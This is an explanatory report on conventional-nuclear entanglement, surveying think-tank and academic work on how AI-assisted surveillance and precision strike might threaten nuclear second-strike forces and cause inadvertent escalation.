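# Conventional-nuclear entanglement: how AI-assisted surveillance and precision strike could threaten nuclear forces

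## What makes a nuclear force survivable, and what is entanglement?

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an opponent from attacking by threatening a nuclear reply. The threat has little value unless the weapons behind it would survive a first strike, so nuclear-armed states go to great lengths to protect them. Analysts use the term "conventional-nuclear entanglement" for the links between these weapons and ordinary military forces: missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, bases and support systems that serve both, and non-nuclear weapons that can strike nuclear ones. Some analysts worry that artificial intelligence (AI), better sensors and precision missiles, all acquired for conventional war, could expose nuclear forces that used to be safe, or convince their owners that they are exposed.

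Second-strike capability is the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the podcast 80,000 Hours that if two rivals both have it, striking first would be suicidal for either. Second-strike capability depends on survivability, which means that enough of the force, and of the systems that command it, must survive the attack to retaliate. Survivability is different from the number of warheads a country owns. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the United Kingdom owns about 225 warheads. Only about 40 of them are at sea at any given time, aboard a single submarine, and Britain would have to rely on those to retaliate after a surprise attack.

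Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, rather than its cities, to take this capability away.

### How each type of force survives

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), name three ways to protect a nuclear force: hardening it, concealing it, and making it large and varied enough that some of it will survive an attack. Most states combine these methods.

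A silo is a reinforced shaft that holds an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). It cannot move, and any opponent with satellites knows where it is, so the missiles' survival depends on hardening and on the number of silos. Hardening gives less protection against more accurate warheads. Lieber and Press calculate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. Planners usually assume an attacker would use two warheads against each silo, according to Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*.

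If the two warheads aimed at each silo succeed or fail independently, a 1985 pair destroys its silo about 17 per cent of the time and a modern pair 99 per cent. Against 200 silos, the older attack leaves about 166 standing on average and the modern one leaves two. The chance that the modern attack destroys all 200 is only about 13 per cent (0.99 to the power of 200). These numbers rest on unclassified models that nobody has tested in war. The assumption of independence may also not hold, because if the attacker has misjudged how hard the silos are, the mistake affects both warheads.

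A country can also avoid losing its silo-based missiles by firing them before the incoming warheads arrive, a policy called launch on warning. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia and the United States have insisted for decades on keeping missiles on high alert for this reason, and that China is developing a similar posture. The policy leaves the leader who must order the launch only minutes to decide whether the warning is real.

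Mobile launchers are large vehicles and far easier to destroy than silos. They survive because an attacker needs to know where they are now, which is much harder than knowing where they were yesterday. Crews move them along roads and hide them under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. The United States has no mobile launchers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, speaking on the same podcast as Lalwani, attributed this to politics, saying Americans would not accept nuclear missiles driving around their cities.

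Missile submarines (SSBNs) rely almost entirely on concealment. Seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. An American boat has tubes for 20 missiles, which Kristensen and Korda estimate carry four or five warheads each, so an attacker that missed a single fully loaded submarine could face 80 to 100 warheads in return. Concealment protects the boats only at sea, however. Of the 14 American boats, two are probably in long-term maintenance at any time, and usually one or two more are in shorter maintenance.

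Bombers are the most exposed because an aircraft parked in the open is easy to see and destroy. Air forces therefore spread their bombers over several airfields in a crisis and plan to get them airborne on warning of an attack. Russia has two strategic bomber bases, Engels and Ukrainka, but during 2025 it dispersed many of its bombers to three other bases.

Nuclear weapons that survive an attack can be used to retaliate only if the order to launch reaches them. Nuclear command and control (NC3, which some authors call C3I) consists of the sensors that detect an attack, the posts where leaders decide what to do, and the communications that carry their decision to the forces. Parts of it are hard to protect, since a radar is a large fixed building and a satellite follows a predictable orbit. Governments usually respond with duplication, burying some command posts, putting others on aircraft,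 and arranging several channels for the same order. For warning, Russia and the United States each use two independent methods, satellites and ground radars, and seek confirmation from both before authorising a retaliatory launch.

The United States relies on silos, submarines and bombers for its nuclear force. Russia and China have all three, plus mobile launchers. The United Kingdom has only submarines, while France has submarines and aircraft. India has aircraft, land-based missiles and a young submarine force, and Pakistan has aircraft and land-based missiles. North Korea depends on land-based missiles. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, but it probably has aircraft, land-based missiles and some missiles at sea.

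### The dispute over counterforce

American strategists have never agreed on how much of a nuclear force an attacker could destroy, or whether trying would be worthwhile. Acton and Panda describe two schools of thought.

Official US strategy is based on the view that reducing the damage from a nuclear war matters. American war plans include an option to strike pre-emptively at an adversary's nuclear forces, command systems and political leadership, to minimise the damage from retaliation. This aim is called damage limitation, and missile defence would serve it by intercepting some of the weapons that the strike missed. Much of the reasoning concerns allies. On this view, a promise to defend Estonia with nuclear weapons will convince Estonians only if Washington believes that the United States could survive the war that followed. The strategy also ties the size of the American arsenal to the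 number of targets. Each new Chinese silo requires two more warheads, and a war against China and Russia together would require still more.

The critics reply that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter, and that China and Russia will always have more than a few. They believe no purchase can end mutual vulnerability, because the other side will respond by hiding its weapons better or building more. Missile defence has the same problem, since it has historically taken several interceptors to stop one warhead reliably, and a warhead is far cheaper than those interceptors. On Estonia, the critics concede that allies have doubts, but attribute them to a lack of trust in the United States, which extra warheads would not fix. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Russia and the United States have pursued counterforce capabilities.

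Defenders of counterforce dispute the claim that it drives arms races. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argued in its proceedings (NIPP (2024)) that Russia and China were expanding their arsenals well before the current US modernisation began, so American targeting cannot be driving them. The timing is right, but it is weak evidence about the cause. US damage-limitation plans are decades older than the modernisation programme, and Russia designed the new weapons it revealed in 2018 to get past American missile defences.

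Acton and Panda do not side with either supporters or critics of damage limitation because, they argue, eighty years without nuclear use have left almost no evidence to judge by, though Acton has argued the critics' case elsewhere. The two schools could disagree even if they accepted the same numbers. If a strike destroyed 95 per cent of the roughly 1,800 warheads that Russia has deployed, about 90 would remain. Supporters would emphasise the roughly 1,700 warheads destroyed, while critics would point out that 90 warheads can destroy dozens of cities and that no president would start a war on those terms.

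Lieber and Press, who favour counterforce with some reservations, point out that modern conventional forces depend on surveillance and precision weapons, which are also the foundation of a counterforce arsenal. The Belfer Center brief concludes that the United States will keep improving them whether or not it sets out to threaten anyone's nuclear weapons. Even if critics persuaded Washington to drop counterforce from its war plans, Russian and Chinese planners would still have to account for these capabilities.

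### Entanglement and inadvertent escalation

Analysts first took this problem seriously in the 1980s, when they were considering a Soviet-American war. The Atlantic Council (2021) lists Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) first among the major works on the subject. The most useful definition is in *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a Carnegie volume in which Russian and Chinese specialists examined what had been a largely American debate. The volume describes three dimensions of entanglement.

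One form of entanglement is the use of delivery systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The standard example is China's DF-26, a missile with a range of more than 3,000 kilometres. Kristensen and Korda count about 300 launchers and think that a third of them have a nuclear role. An American commander who wanted to stop DF-26s from firing at ships or air bases would struggle to avoid hitting the launchers with a nuclear role. Four other states (India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia) also field dual-capable missiles.

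Another form of entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear forces and their support. Russia keeps its missile submarines and strategic bombers at the same bases as general-purpose ships and aircraft, so a raid on the general-purpose forces could also destroy nuclear ones. Arbatov and his Russian co-authors say that Moscow did this for economic and administrative reasons and did not intend the nuclear weapons to shield the conventional ones. The Chinese contributors, Tong Zhao and Li Bin, say much the same of China, but add that Beijing is now finding the arrangement useful and is reluctant to undo it.

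The remaining dimension, which Acton calls the most important, is the threat that non-nuclear weapons pose to nuclear weapons and their command systems. The United States relies on large radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska both to warn of a missile attack and to guide missile defences. Russia could hit some of them with conventional weapons. Even if it did so only to weaken the defences, the United States would lose part of its nuclear warning. Acton (2018) argues in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly reach such dual-use assets, even in space or far from the fighting.

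Analysts fear inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act escalates a conflict in a way that the people responsible neither expected nor intended. Suppose an admiral orders a strike on a Russian naval base to sink attack submarines, and the missiles also sink two boats carrying nuclear weapons. Even though the order was lawful and the missiles worked, Russian leaders might see the strike as the start of a campaign to disarm their country.

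Inadvertent escalation is easy to confuse with three other routes to nuclear use. In an accidental launch, a technical fault or mishap fires the missile without anyone deciding to. In an unauthorised launch, someone decides to fire without the authority to do so. In a deliberate first strike, a government wants a nuclear attack and knows it is starting one. Inadvertent escalation may also end with a legitimate leader deliberately ordering a nuclear launch, in the belief that the weapons will otherwise be lost. The inadvertent part comes earlier, when a conventional act produces that belief. Codes and locks on warheads, which help against accidents and rogue officers, therefore do not help against inadvertent escalation.

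Some experts doubt that the danger is serious. Arbatov and his colleagues report that Russian strategists mostly think of nuclear war as a deliberate choice by a government, and see little to worry about because they believe no government would make it. Zhao and Li found that many Chinese experts attribute the risk of escalation to how states deploy and use weapons, not to technology itself. Some also suspect that American talk of escalation is meant to hold back China's military modernisation. Zhao and Li themselves consider the risk real and growing, though smaller than many foreigners suppose. Acton argues that the sceptics' confidence increases the danger, because leaders who think inadvertent escalation is unlikely will take fewer precautions in peacetime and interpret ambiguous events in the worst light during a war.

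### Destroyed, destroyable, and feared to be destroyable

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish between three claims that need different evidence. One is that a force has been destroyed, which satellite photographs can often confirm. For example, Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers in 2025, and the rest of the fleet can still be counted.

Estimates of whether a nuclear force could be destroyed depend on their assumptions. Leitenberg (2026) objects to treating counterforce capability as something a country simply has or lacks. It depends on how well the target state has hardened and dispersed its weapons, on the attacker's accuracy, yield and tactics, and on whether the attacker has already been struck. The 99 per cent figure for silos applies only if the missiles are still in them, because the attacker's warheads would hit empty silos if the owner launched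 on warning.

A government can misjudge whether its nuclear force is vulnerable. Russia's leaders have long worried about a massive disarming strike with conventional precision weapons. Acton and colleagues judge that the effectiveness of such a strike would be "highly questionable", even with missile defences behind it, but the Russian authors warn that Moscow might use nuclear weapons early, or even pre-emptively, if it thought one was starting. A government could also wrongly believe that its force was safe. If an enemy had secretly learned to follow its submarines, the government would feel no pressure to escalate until it found out.

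Claims about AI often contain two of these at once. Acton and Panda write that China's use of advanced AI in surveillance may end up "threatening (or at least appearing to threaten)" American nuclear forces, especially submarines. Testing whether the threat is real requires oceanography and sensor ranges, while testing whether it appears real requires knowing what officials in Washington believe about Chinese sensors and how they would act on that belief in a crisis.

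## What do think tanks say AI will do to nuclear survivability?

Much of the writing on AI and nuclear weapons is about using AI inside the nuclear system, whether to detect an attack, advise a president, or help carry out a launch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes a growing number of these studies, but adds that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. Several think tanks have studied those capabilities by looking at conventional forces instead. They worry that AI could make these forces so good at finding and hitting targets that a nuclear-armed opponent begins to doubt its deterrent.

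### The argument in five premises

Few of these authors set out the whole argument in one place. In full, it runs as follows:

1. AI makes a military better at finding targets and hitting them.
2. Militaries adopt AI for conventional war.
3. In a war between nuclear-armed states, conventional forces that use AI strike, disable or closely track nuclear weapons, or systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.
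4. The owner of those weapons comes to fear that it is losing its ability to retaliate.
5. That fear puts its leaders under pressure to escalate, perhaps by using nuclear weapons while they still can.

SIPRI (2025) describes a scenario in which a state uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that supports its opponent's conventional and nuclear weapons. The attacker may want only an advantage in the conventional fighting, but the opponent responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

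The argument works only if all five premises hold, so it can be much less likely to hold than any one of them. Suppose a war has begun and the first two premises are certain. If each of the other three has a 50 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five hold in one war out of eight. At 80 per cent each, all five hold in about half of wars. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show how much the result depends on the last three premises, which are also the hardest to study.

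A government that overrates its opponent's AI may fear that its nuclear deterrent is vulnerable even if the AI works poorly.

### SIPRI's version

In their SIPRI paper, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer come closest to stating all five premises. They focus on non-nuclear uses of AI, leaving out its use in nuclear command and in nuclear delivery vehicles such as Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone. They write that militaries want AI for faster decisions and for weapons that can operate with less human control, and that these uses could amplify the dangers entanglement already creates. Autonomy in weapons with counterforce potential could threaten second-strike capabilities. A state that believes a nuclear attack is imminent may then decide that striking first is its best option.

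The paper cites Acton's 2018 article on entanglement, which concerns non-nuclear weapons in general. It cites a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for the claim that AI could make an attack look more promising to both sides. The combined argument therefore extends Acton's theory with a claim about AI that is not his.

SIPRI is cautious about whether the technology works. The paper lists wider reach and better battlefield awareness as "perceived benefits" of military AI, alongside its technical limits. The software can be biased, can fail in unfamiliar conditions, and often gives no reasons that an operator could check. A system that misidentified a threat could also cause escalation. The five premises describe a different danger, in which AI works well enough to expose an opponent's nuclear forces. Evidence that military AI is unreliable suggests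 that such exposure is less likely and that false alarms are more likely.

Chernavskikh and Palayer leave open whether AI creates new risks of nuclear escalation, worsens existing ones or changes the nature of escalation altogether. They say that researchers have done relatively little work on AI outside nuclear systems. SIPRI also considered the question of new versus existing risks at a three-scenario workshop with participants from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. In 2020, SIPRI had already warned that the race to adopt military AI could damage relations between nuclear-armed states even before anyone applied it to nuclear weapons.

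### CNAS and the Pentagon's priorities

CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl and two co-authors, divides the subject into three categories: AI in nuclear command and control, AI's effect on the structure of the nuclear balance, and the entanglement of AI-enabled conventional systems with nuclear risks. Written for foreign-policy generalists, the paper draws on existing analysis of the United States, China and Russia. It says each category could create risk, and that how much depends on the role humans keep, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence.

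Survivability depends most on the balance between attack and defence. If AI helps an attacker find launchers more than it helps crews hide them, the crews' government will have good reason to worry about better sensors. If it helps the crews more, for instance by planning deceptive movements, the first premise could be true and the fourth false. The summary of the CNAS report treats this balance as a factor to assess and does not say which side AI will help more.

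In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 article on AI in the nuclear chain of command. They report that nuclear applications are a lower priority for the Pentagon, which is mainly interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. American forces used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. This is good evidence for the second premise, at least for the United States.

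In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. This is the best-known safeguard in the field but, like codes and locks on warheads, it doesn't address entanglement. A human already makes the nuclear decision at the end of the five premises.

### NTI's interviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) report the range of answers in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* and say that these are not a consensus. Many interviewees were concerned that new technologies, including AI, could make nuclear forces more vulnerable.

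Shaw and colleagues conclude that secrecy no longer protects nuclear forces as well as it did. The first integrated American nuclear war plan, produced in 1960, required a model of the Soviet arsenal that listed each target's probable location, resistance to blast and importance. Building such a model took years of painstaking intelligence work, and secrecy was the best defence against it. Companies now sell detailed satellite images, phones and cameras record almost everything around them, and AI can search the results for patterns.

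NTI's example is a Ukrainian missile strike on New Year's Day 2023 that killed 89 Russian soldiers in occupied Donetsk. The Russian government said the soldiers had given away their position by using mobile phones, an explanation that blamed the dead. Even if that is true, the strike hit troops gathered in one place with their phones on, so it reveals little about the risk to a submarine on patrol, whose crew has no phone signal to leak. The case is more relevant to mobile launcher crews, although they can leave their phones behind. NTI argues that personal discipline is no longer enough, because everyone else has sensors too.

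The interviewees' most unusual idea is to attack the people who run a nuclear arsenal rather than its missiles. An adversary could use commercial data to identify them, then deceive, harass or distract large numbers of them at once. One interviewee described such an operation, planned over years, that would cut an opponent's ability to retaliate by 10 per cent or more. Acton and Panda put the number of deployed American warheads at about 1,800, so a 10 per cent loss would leave about 1,620. Such an attack would be far from disarming, but it might still frighten a president who could not tell whether the losses would stop there.

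On escalation, the NTI paper emphasises warning. If conventional missiles can strike nuclear targets quickly, a government that detects incoming missiles may not know what they carry, and could answer a conventional attack as though it were nuclear. The paper mostly considers an adversary who attacks nuclear forces on purpose, and says little about conventional campaigns that hit those forces by accident. It also says AI could combine data from more warning sensors and reduce false alarms, giving leaders a better chance of holding back, which counts against the fifth premise.

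### CSIS's exercises

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, examined many of the same issues in a two-year study with the University of California, Berkeley, in 2020. *Key Takeaways from Under the Nuclear Shadow*, by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, summarises the study's findings on situational awareness, the ability to see what is happening in a crisis and to tell real attacks from false alarms. According to the paper, the systems that watched nuclear forces and those that watched the conventional battlefield were mostly separate until about 1990. It describes the two as merging into a single network from 2020 onwards.

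The study describes three routes to escalation. First, surveillance can provoke an opponent who mistakes it for preparation to attack. Second, leaders can be overwhelmed by information and misread it. The third is entanglement, in which leaders can no longer separate nuclear risks from conventional ones, partly because conventional sensors collect information on nuclear forces and help to target them. This is most of the argument that SIPRI's paper made five years later, but AI has a minor part in it. AI software for analysts is only one of the 28 technologies the study lists, which also include underwater drones and plants engineered as sensors.

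Hersman and colleagues also ran eight tabletop exercises to test how people would behave. More than 150 participants talked through fictional crises and decided which surveillance tools to use. In one scenario, North Korea seized a South Korean island in 2025. Another began with a near-collision between Chinese and Taiwanese ships in 2024. The participants were wary of sensors that had to enter an opponent's territory or networks, and often weighed the risk of provocation more heavily than the value of the information.

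This is some of the only behavioural evidence in the debate. It counts against the third premise because it suggests that political leaders might keep conventional forces away from nuclear ones. However, it comes from discussions of the early stages of a crisis, and a commander who is losing ships to missiles might choose differently. The exercises also asked participants whether to watch an opponent, not how they would react to being watched.

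### Reports that hold part of the argument

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records a roundtable of more than 60 people in Washington. One sentence in it describes how an attacker could use AI to find and destroy hidden nuclear weapons, so their owner might feel compelled to use them or lose them. That sentence does not mention conventional war as a step toward nuclear use. Most of the discussion concerned AI inside nuclear command, and the participants did not agree on whether AI would make the nuclear world safer or more dangerous.

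They did agree that the risks of AI in surveillance could be managed. They seem to have meant the risk of error, which better testing can reduce. In the five premises, however, the problem comes from surveillance being accurate, so better testing would make it worse.

In a background paper for the roundtable, Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology writes that the American agency that analyses satellite images already uses machine learning, software that learns patterns from data, because there are too many images for people to examine. Much American targeting, both nuclear and conventional, is based on those images. Long says that using machine learning this way has caused no risky results so far, and that it may help prevent mistakes like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

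His point about mistakes also applies to entanglement. Software that could distinguish a nuclear DF-26 launcher from a conventional one would let an American commander spare the nuclear one. But it would also show the United States where China's nuclear launchers were, which is what Chinese leaders would fear. They would have to trust that the commander was using the information to avoid those launchers.

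Acton and Panda write that Chinese surveillance might threaten American submarines, or only appear to. They include AI in a list of uncertainties about the future of American power, and say only that it "may further stress" American planning. They do not describe a crisis in which a president fears for the submarines and escalates. In most of the literature, by contrast, the United States is the country whose sensors others fear.

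### A different question at Carnegie

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani mainly discuss whether a state could use AI to deliberately remove an opponent's second-strike capability. It might try to destroy the whole arsenal, disable the command system, or build missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. Winter-Levy says finding every submarine at once would be extremely difficult, but stresses that any forecast is very uncertain. He cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Both guests make an exception for very sudden progress in AI.

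Lalwani asks whether the president would believe a claim that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. Such doubt helps to prevent a deliberate attack, because the attacker needs to be sure of destroying every weapon. In the entanglement argument, doubt is harmful because the weapons' owner needs to be confident that enough of them will survive, and even sensors too unreliable to persuade an attacker could undermine that confidence.

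The two positions are therefore compatible, although the podcast is relevant to the fourth premise. If disarming a major nuclear power is as hard as Winter-Levy says, a well-informed Russian or Chinese government has less reason to panic when it loses some launchers.

### Horizons, confidence and evidence

The table lists which of the five premises each source states, along with its time horizon, confidence and evidence.

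| Source | Premises stated | Time horizon | Confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | All five, with the first as a perceived benefit | None given | "May" and "could"; leaves open whether the risks are new | Existing research and judgement |
| CNAS | 2 and 3, in its summary | None given | Potential risk, depending on three factors | Synthesis of existing analysis |
| Shaw and colleagues (NTI) | 1, 3 and 5, mostly for deliberate attacks | None given | Range of views, no consensus | 32 interviews |
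| Hersman and colleagues (CSIS) | 1, 2, 3 and 5, for surveillance technology in general | 2020 onwards; scenarios set in 2024 and 2025 | Firm that the systems are merging, tentative on escalation | Eight tabletop exercises and a technology review |
| Federation of American Scientists | 1, 2, 4 and 5, without the link through conventional war | None given | "May"; no single thesis | Roundtable and two background papers |
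| Acton and Panda | 1 and 4, for American forces | None given | Listed as an uncertainty | Judgement |
| Scharre and Depp | 2 | The present | Stated as fact | Judgement on current Pentagon practice |
| 80,000 Hours | Doubts that 1 goes far enough to disarm a rival | 20 years and beyond, for submarines | Extremely hard, with great uncertainty | Technical reasoning and Stefanick's research |

Most of the warnings give no date or probability, so they are hard to prove wrong. Stefanick's forecast about submarines is the clearest exception. The reports are also not fully independent of one another. SIPRI relies partly on CNAS, and CNAS set out to synthesise what others had written. Panda co-wrote both the Carnegie report and one of the two background papers for the Federation of American Scientists.

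The evidence is thinnest on the fourth premise, which concerns what governments in Beijing, Moscow and elsewhere believe about their own forces. Hersman and colleagues warned in 2020 that decision-makers have few tools for learning how nuclear-armed adversaries see surveillance technology, and so have to guess. Saalman (2026) provides a little evidence in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a SIPRI survey that draws on official documents and technical, media and industry reports. She finds Chinese experts who worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and intensify escalation, even as China pursues similar technology and builds it into weapons such as the DF-26.

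Other Chinese scholars are less worried. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which Saalman summarises, argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about one another, and that a country worried about a first strike could strengthen its silos. This would not protect mobile launchers or submarines. All of these writers are academics and analysts, so their views are only indirect evidence of what China's leaders would think if they began losing launchers in a war.

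## How can a conventional war threaten nuclear forces without anyone intending it?

A government that began losing nuclear launchers in a conventional war would want to know whether its enemy meant to destroy them. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), Barry Posen, a political scientist now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how such losses could happen without anyone intending them. He examined NATO's northern flank, the seas off Norway where Western navies expected to fight the Soviet fleet. American attack submarines searched the Arctic for Soviet submarines that carried nuclear weapons. A navy at war has good reason to sink the enemy submarines it finds, and each missile submarine it sank would have weakened the Soviet nuclear deterrent.

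Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, extended the argument to land and air warfare. He describes escalation as a "natural accompaniment" of conventional fighting that requires neither an accident nor a leader who wants nuclear war. For example, an air force that has to bomb bridges begins by destroying the radars and anti-aircraft missiles along the route. If the same defences protect a missile base, this standard part of an air campaign also leaves the other side's nuclear missiles open to attack.

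Small losses also add up. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and a conventional campaign happens to destroy 5 per cent of the remaining ones each day. After two weeks, about 49 are left. That may still be plenty to retaliate with, but the country doesn't know whether the losses will stop, and it would be better placed to act on day five than on day fourteen. In a 1982 article, Posen urged the leaders of both superpowers to recognise these pressures in advance and guard against them.

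### Acton's three mechanisms

Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* applies this reasoning to nuclear command systems, covering Chinese and Russian attacks on the United States as well as American attacks on China and Russia. His central idea is the incidental attack, in which one side strikes a radar, satellite or communications link to hamper its opponent's conventional operations but also damages the opponent's ability to conduct nuclear ones.

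*Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) gives several reasons why such attacks have become more likely. Weapons that can reach command systems have improved, and digital equipment has exposed those systems to cyber interference. The United States has cut spare capacity and relies more on equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional operations. All three countries' plans for conventional war also seem to put more emphasis on attacking enemy command systems.

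Acton identifies three mechanisms that could turn an incidental attack into nuclear escalation. The oldest, crisis instability, would most likely begin with an American strike. Russia's ground-based radars watch for nuclear missiles, but they also track objects in space, which could help Moscow attack American satellites. An American commander who wanted to protect those satellites would have a sound conventional reason to bomb a radar. Having lost part of their nuclear warning system, Russian leaders might infer that the United States was trying to undermine their deterrent and would attack their nuclear missiles next. They would then have a reason to use some of those missiles first.

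Acton thinks nuclear threats would be a more likely response than nuclear use. Russia or China might also try to protect its mobile missiles by sending them out of their bases, which Washington could misread as preparation for an attack.

Geography can make these strikes hard to avoid. Acton (2019) points out in *For Better or for Worse* that NATO keeps only limited forces in and around the Baltic states and would have to rush in reinforcements if Russia attacked. To gain time for them to arrive, the United States would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems. A larger garrison would reduce the need for those strikes, although Moscow would certainly find it provocative.

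In the second mechanism, misinterpreted warning, China or Russia strikes and the United States misunderstands why. Suppose Russia is firing conventional ballistic missiles at targets in Europe and American defences are shooting them down. Russia attacks the American early-warning system because it helps guide those defences. Officials in Washington see that they are losing the sensors that would detect a nuclear attack on the United States. They may infer that Russia is about to launch a limited nuclear strike on the American homeland and wants to prevent its interception. The United States might then escalate to forestall that strike or frighten Russia out of it.

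American officials could reason this way without fearing for their own deterrent, because their submarines at sea would survive. Misinterpreted warning therefore does not depend on the fourth premise, that the owner fears losing its ability to retaliate. The mechanism is worth taking seriously because, according to an analysis in Lawfare, great powers often assume that an opponent would use nuclear weapons in the same circumstances as they would, or plan for the worst and assume that it would do so sooner.

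The third mechanism, the damage-limitation window, arises because the United States plans to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as it can if a war turns nuclear. To have any chance of doing so, it needs reconnaissance satellites to find mobile missiles and early-warning sensors to direct its missile defences. If China began to degrade these systems during a conventional war, or if American officials feared that it was about to, those officials might conclude that they would lose this option before they needed it. They would then be under pressure to act while they still could.

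Some readers took this to mean that the United States could disarm China or Russia. Acton later added a preface saying that he has long believed the opposite. He argues that decision-makers may be reluctant to abandon an option they have planned for, and that political leaders may not understand how badly it would work. The option may also be useful short of war. Talmadge (2019) explains that an American nuclear advantage could make Washington less likely than Beijing to back down in a crisis, which is probably why the United States regards China's efforts to protect its nuclear weapons as threatening. In this mechanism, the United States fears losing its ability to destroy Chinese nuclear weapons, while its own second-strike capability is never in doubt.

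If Washington did respond with nuclear weapons, Acton thinks it would more likely use a few to scare its opponent into backing down than try to disarm it. In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration threatened to consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems. Acton calls the threat disproportionate and warns that opponents may dismiss it as bluster. He thinks conventional retaliation is more likely, for instance against anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or Russia. Even that would be a serious step if the United States had been avoiding deep strikes to keep the war limited.

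### Why satellites and radars matter so much

Early-warning satellites are tempting targets in a conventional war because, as Zhao and Li explain in the Carnegie volume, longer warning lets a regional missile defence system protect a larger area. Some Chinese experts have therefore argued that China should consider destroying American early-warning satellites in a war over Taiwan, so that more of its conventional missiles get through.

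These experts seem to expect that the United States would understand the limited purpose of such an attack. They reason that China could not hope to destroy America's huge nuclear force, so Washington would have no reason to fear that it was trying. Zhao and Li think this overlooks the possibility that American officials might suspect China of preparing to use one or two nuclear weapons to frighten them, since blinding the satellites would make sense for that purpose too.

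Russia depends more on its satellites because most of its nuclear strength is in silos, and it relies on being able to launch those missiles before they are hit. Arbatov and his co-authors write that losing early-warning satellites could lead Moscow to begin the launch sequence. Moscow would probably still wait for ground radars to confirm an attack before launching, but it could also treat the radars' destruction as confirmation. Losing the satellites would therefore be much more dangerous if conventional strikes had already disabled radars on Russia's borders.

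The Russian authors doubt that either side would deliberately attack early-warning satellites in a conventional war. They worry more about attacks on communications satellites, which both sides would consider legitimate targets and which often occupy the same high orbits as the early-warning ones. They think such attacks would very probably destroy a few early-warning satellites by mistake. In 2017 Russia had only two of its new model of early-warning satellite in operation, so losing even one would have been serious.

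Disabling an opponent's early-warning satellites also makes false alarms harder to correct. In 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Many analysts believe that Russia's satellites helped correct the mistake. American officers have only two or three minutes to evaluate the first signs of an attack. If China had disabled their satellites, they would have to judge an ambiguous radar signal without a second source.

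New conventional weapons could put more early-warning radars and satellites at risk. When Acton reviewed the subject in 2019, only one of the large American warning radars, at Fylingdales in England, seemed likely to play a significant part in defending against conventional ballistic missiles. Longer-range conventional missiles would give other radars a similar role. Ground radars can barely detect boost-glide weapons, which a rocket launches and which then glide through the upper atmosphere at very high speed. If the United States deployed conventional ones, Russia would need its early-warning satellites to detect them, giving the United States a new reason to shoot those satellites down.

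### The DF-26 and ambiguity before launch

A related problem arises when one side cannot tell what kind of warhead a missile carries. Discussion has often centred on missiles in flight, the case NTI's paper emphasises. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020), published by the Carnegie Endowment (2020), concludes that ambiguity before launch is probably more dangerous, given both the likelihood and the consequences of a mistake.

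American forces could mistake China's conventional missiles for nuclear ones, or nuclear missiles for conventional ones, as Acton explained in an interview that Brown wrote up in *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*. In the first case, China deploys conventional DF-26 missiles, American intelligence identifies them as nuclear, and Washington wrongly believes that China has escalated. In the second, China deploys nuclear DF-26s, and American forces take them for conventional missiles and find and destroy them, which Beijing sees as an attack on its nuclear arsenal.

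The DF-26 makes both mistakes easy. Zhao and Li cite Chinese military experts who say that the nuclear and conventional versions use the same missile body and that crews can change the warhead quickly as the battle requires. China has kept a small nuclear arsenal, and it uses missiles that can do either job so that it can deal with more kinds of threat. Popular Science's *China's ambiguous missile strategy is risky* reproduces evidence that Acton collected from Chinese state television. The evidence suggests that at least one brigade, based at Korla in western China, already handles both versions.

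Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 100 of China's 300 or so DF-26 launchers have a nuclear role. If that is right and an attacker finds launchers at random, destroying three gives a 70 per cent chance of hitting at least one with a nuclear role, and destroying ten gives a chance of about 98 per cent. A launcher with a nuclear role might be carrying a conventional missile when it is hit, so the chance of destroying a nuclear weapon is lower. Even then, China's leaders would have lost part of the force they planned to use for nuclear missions.

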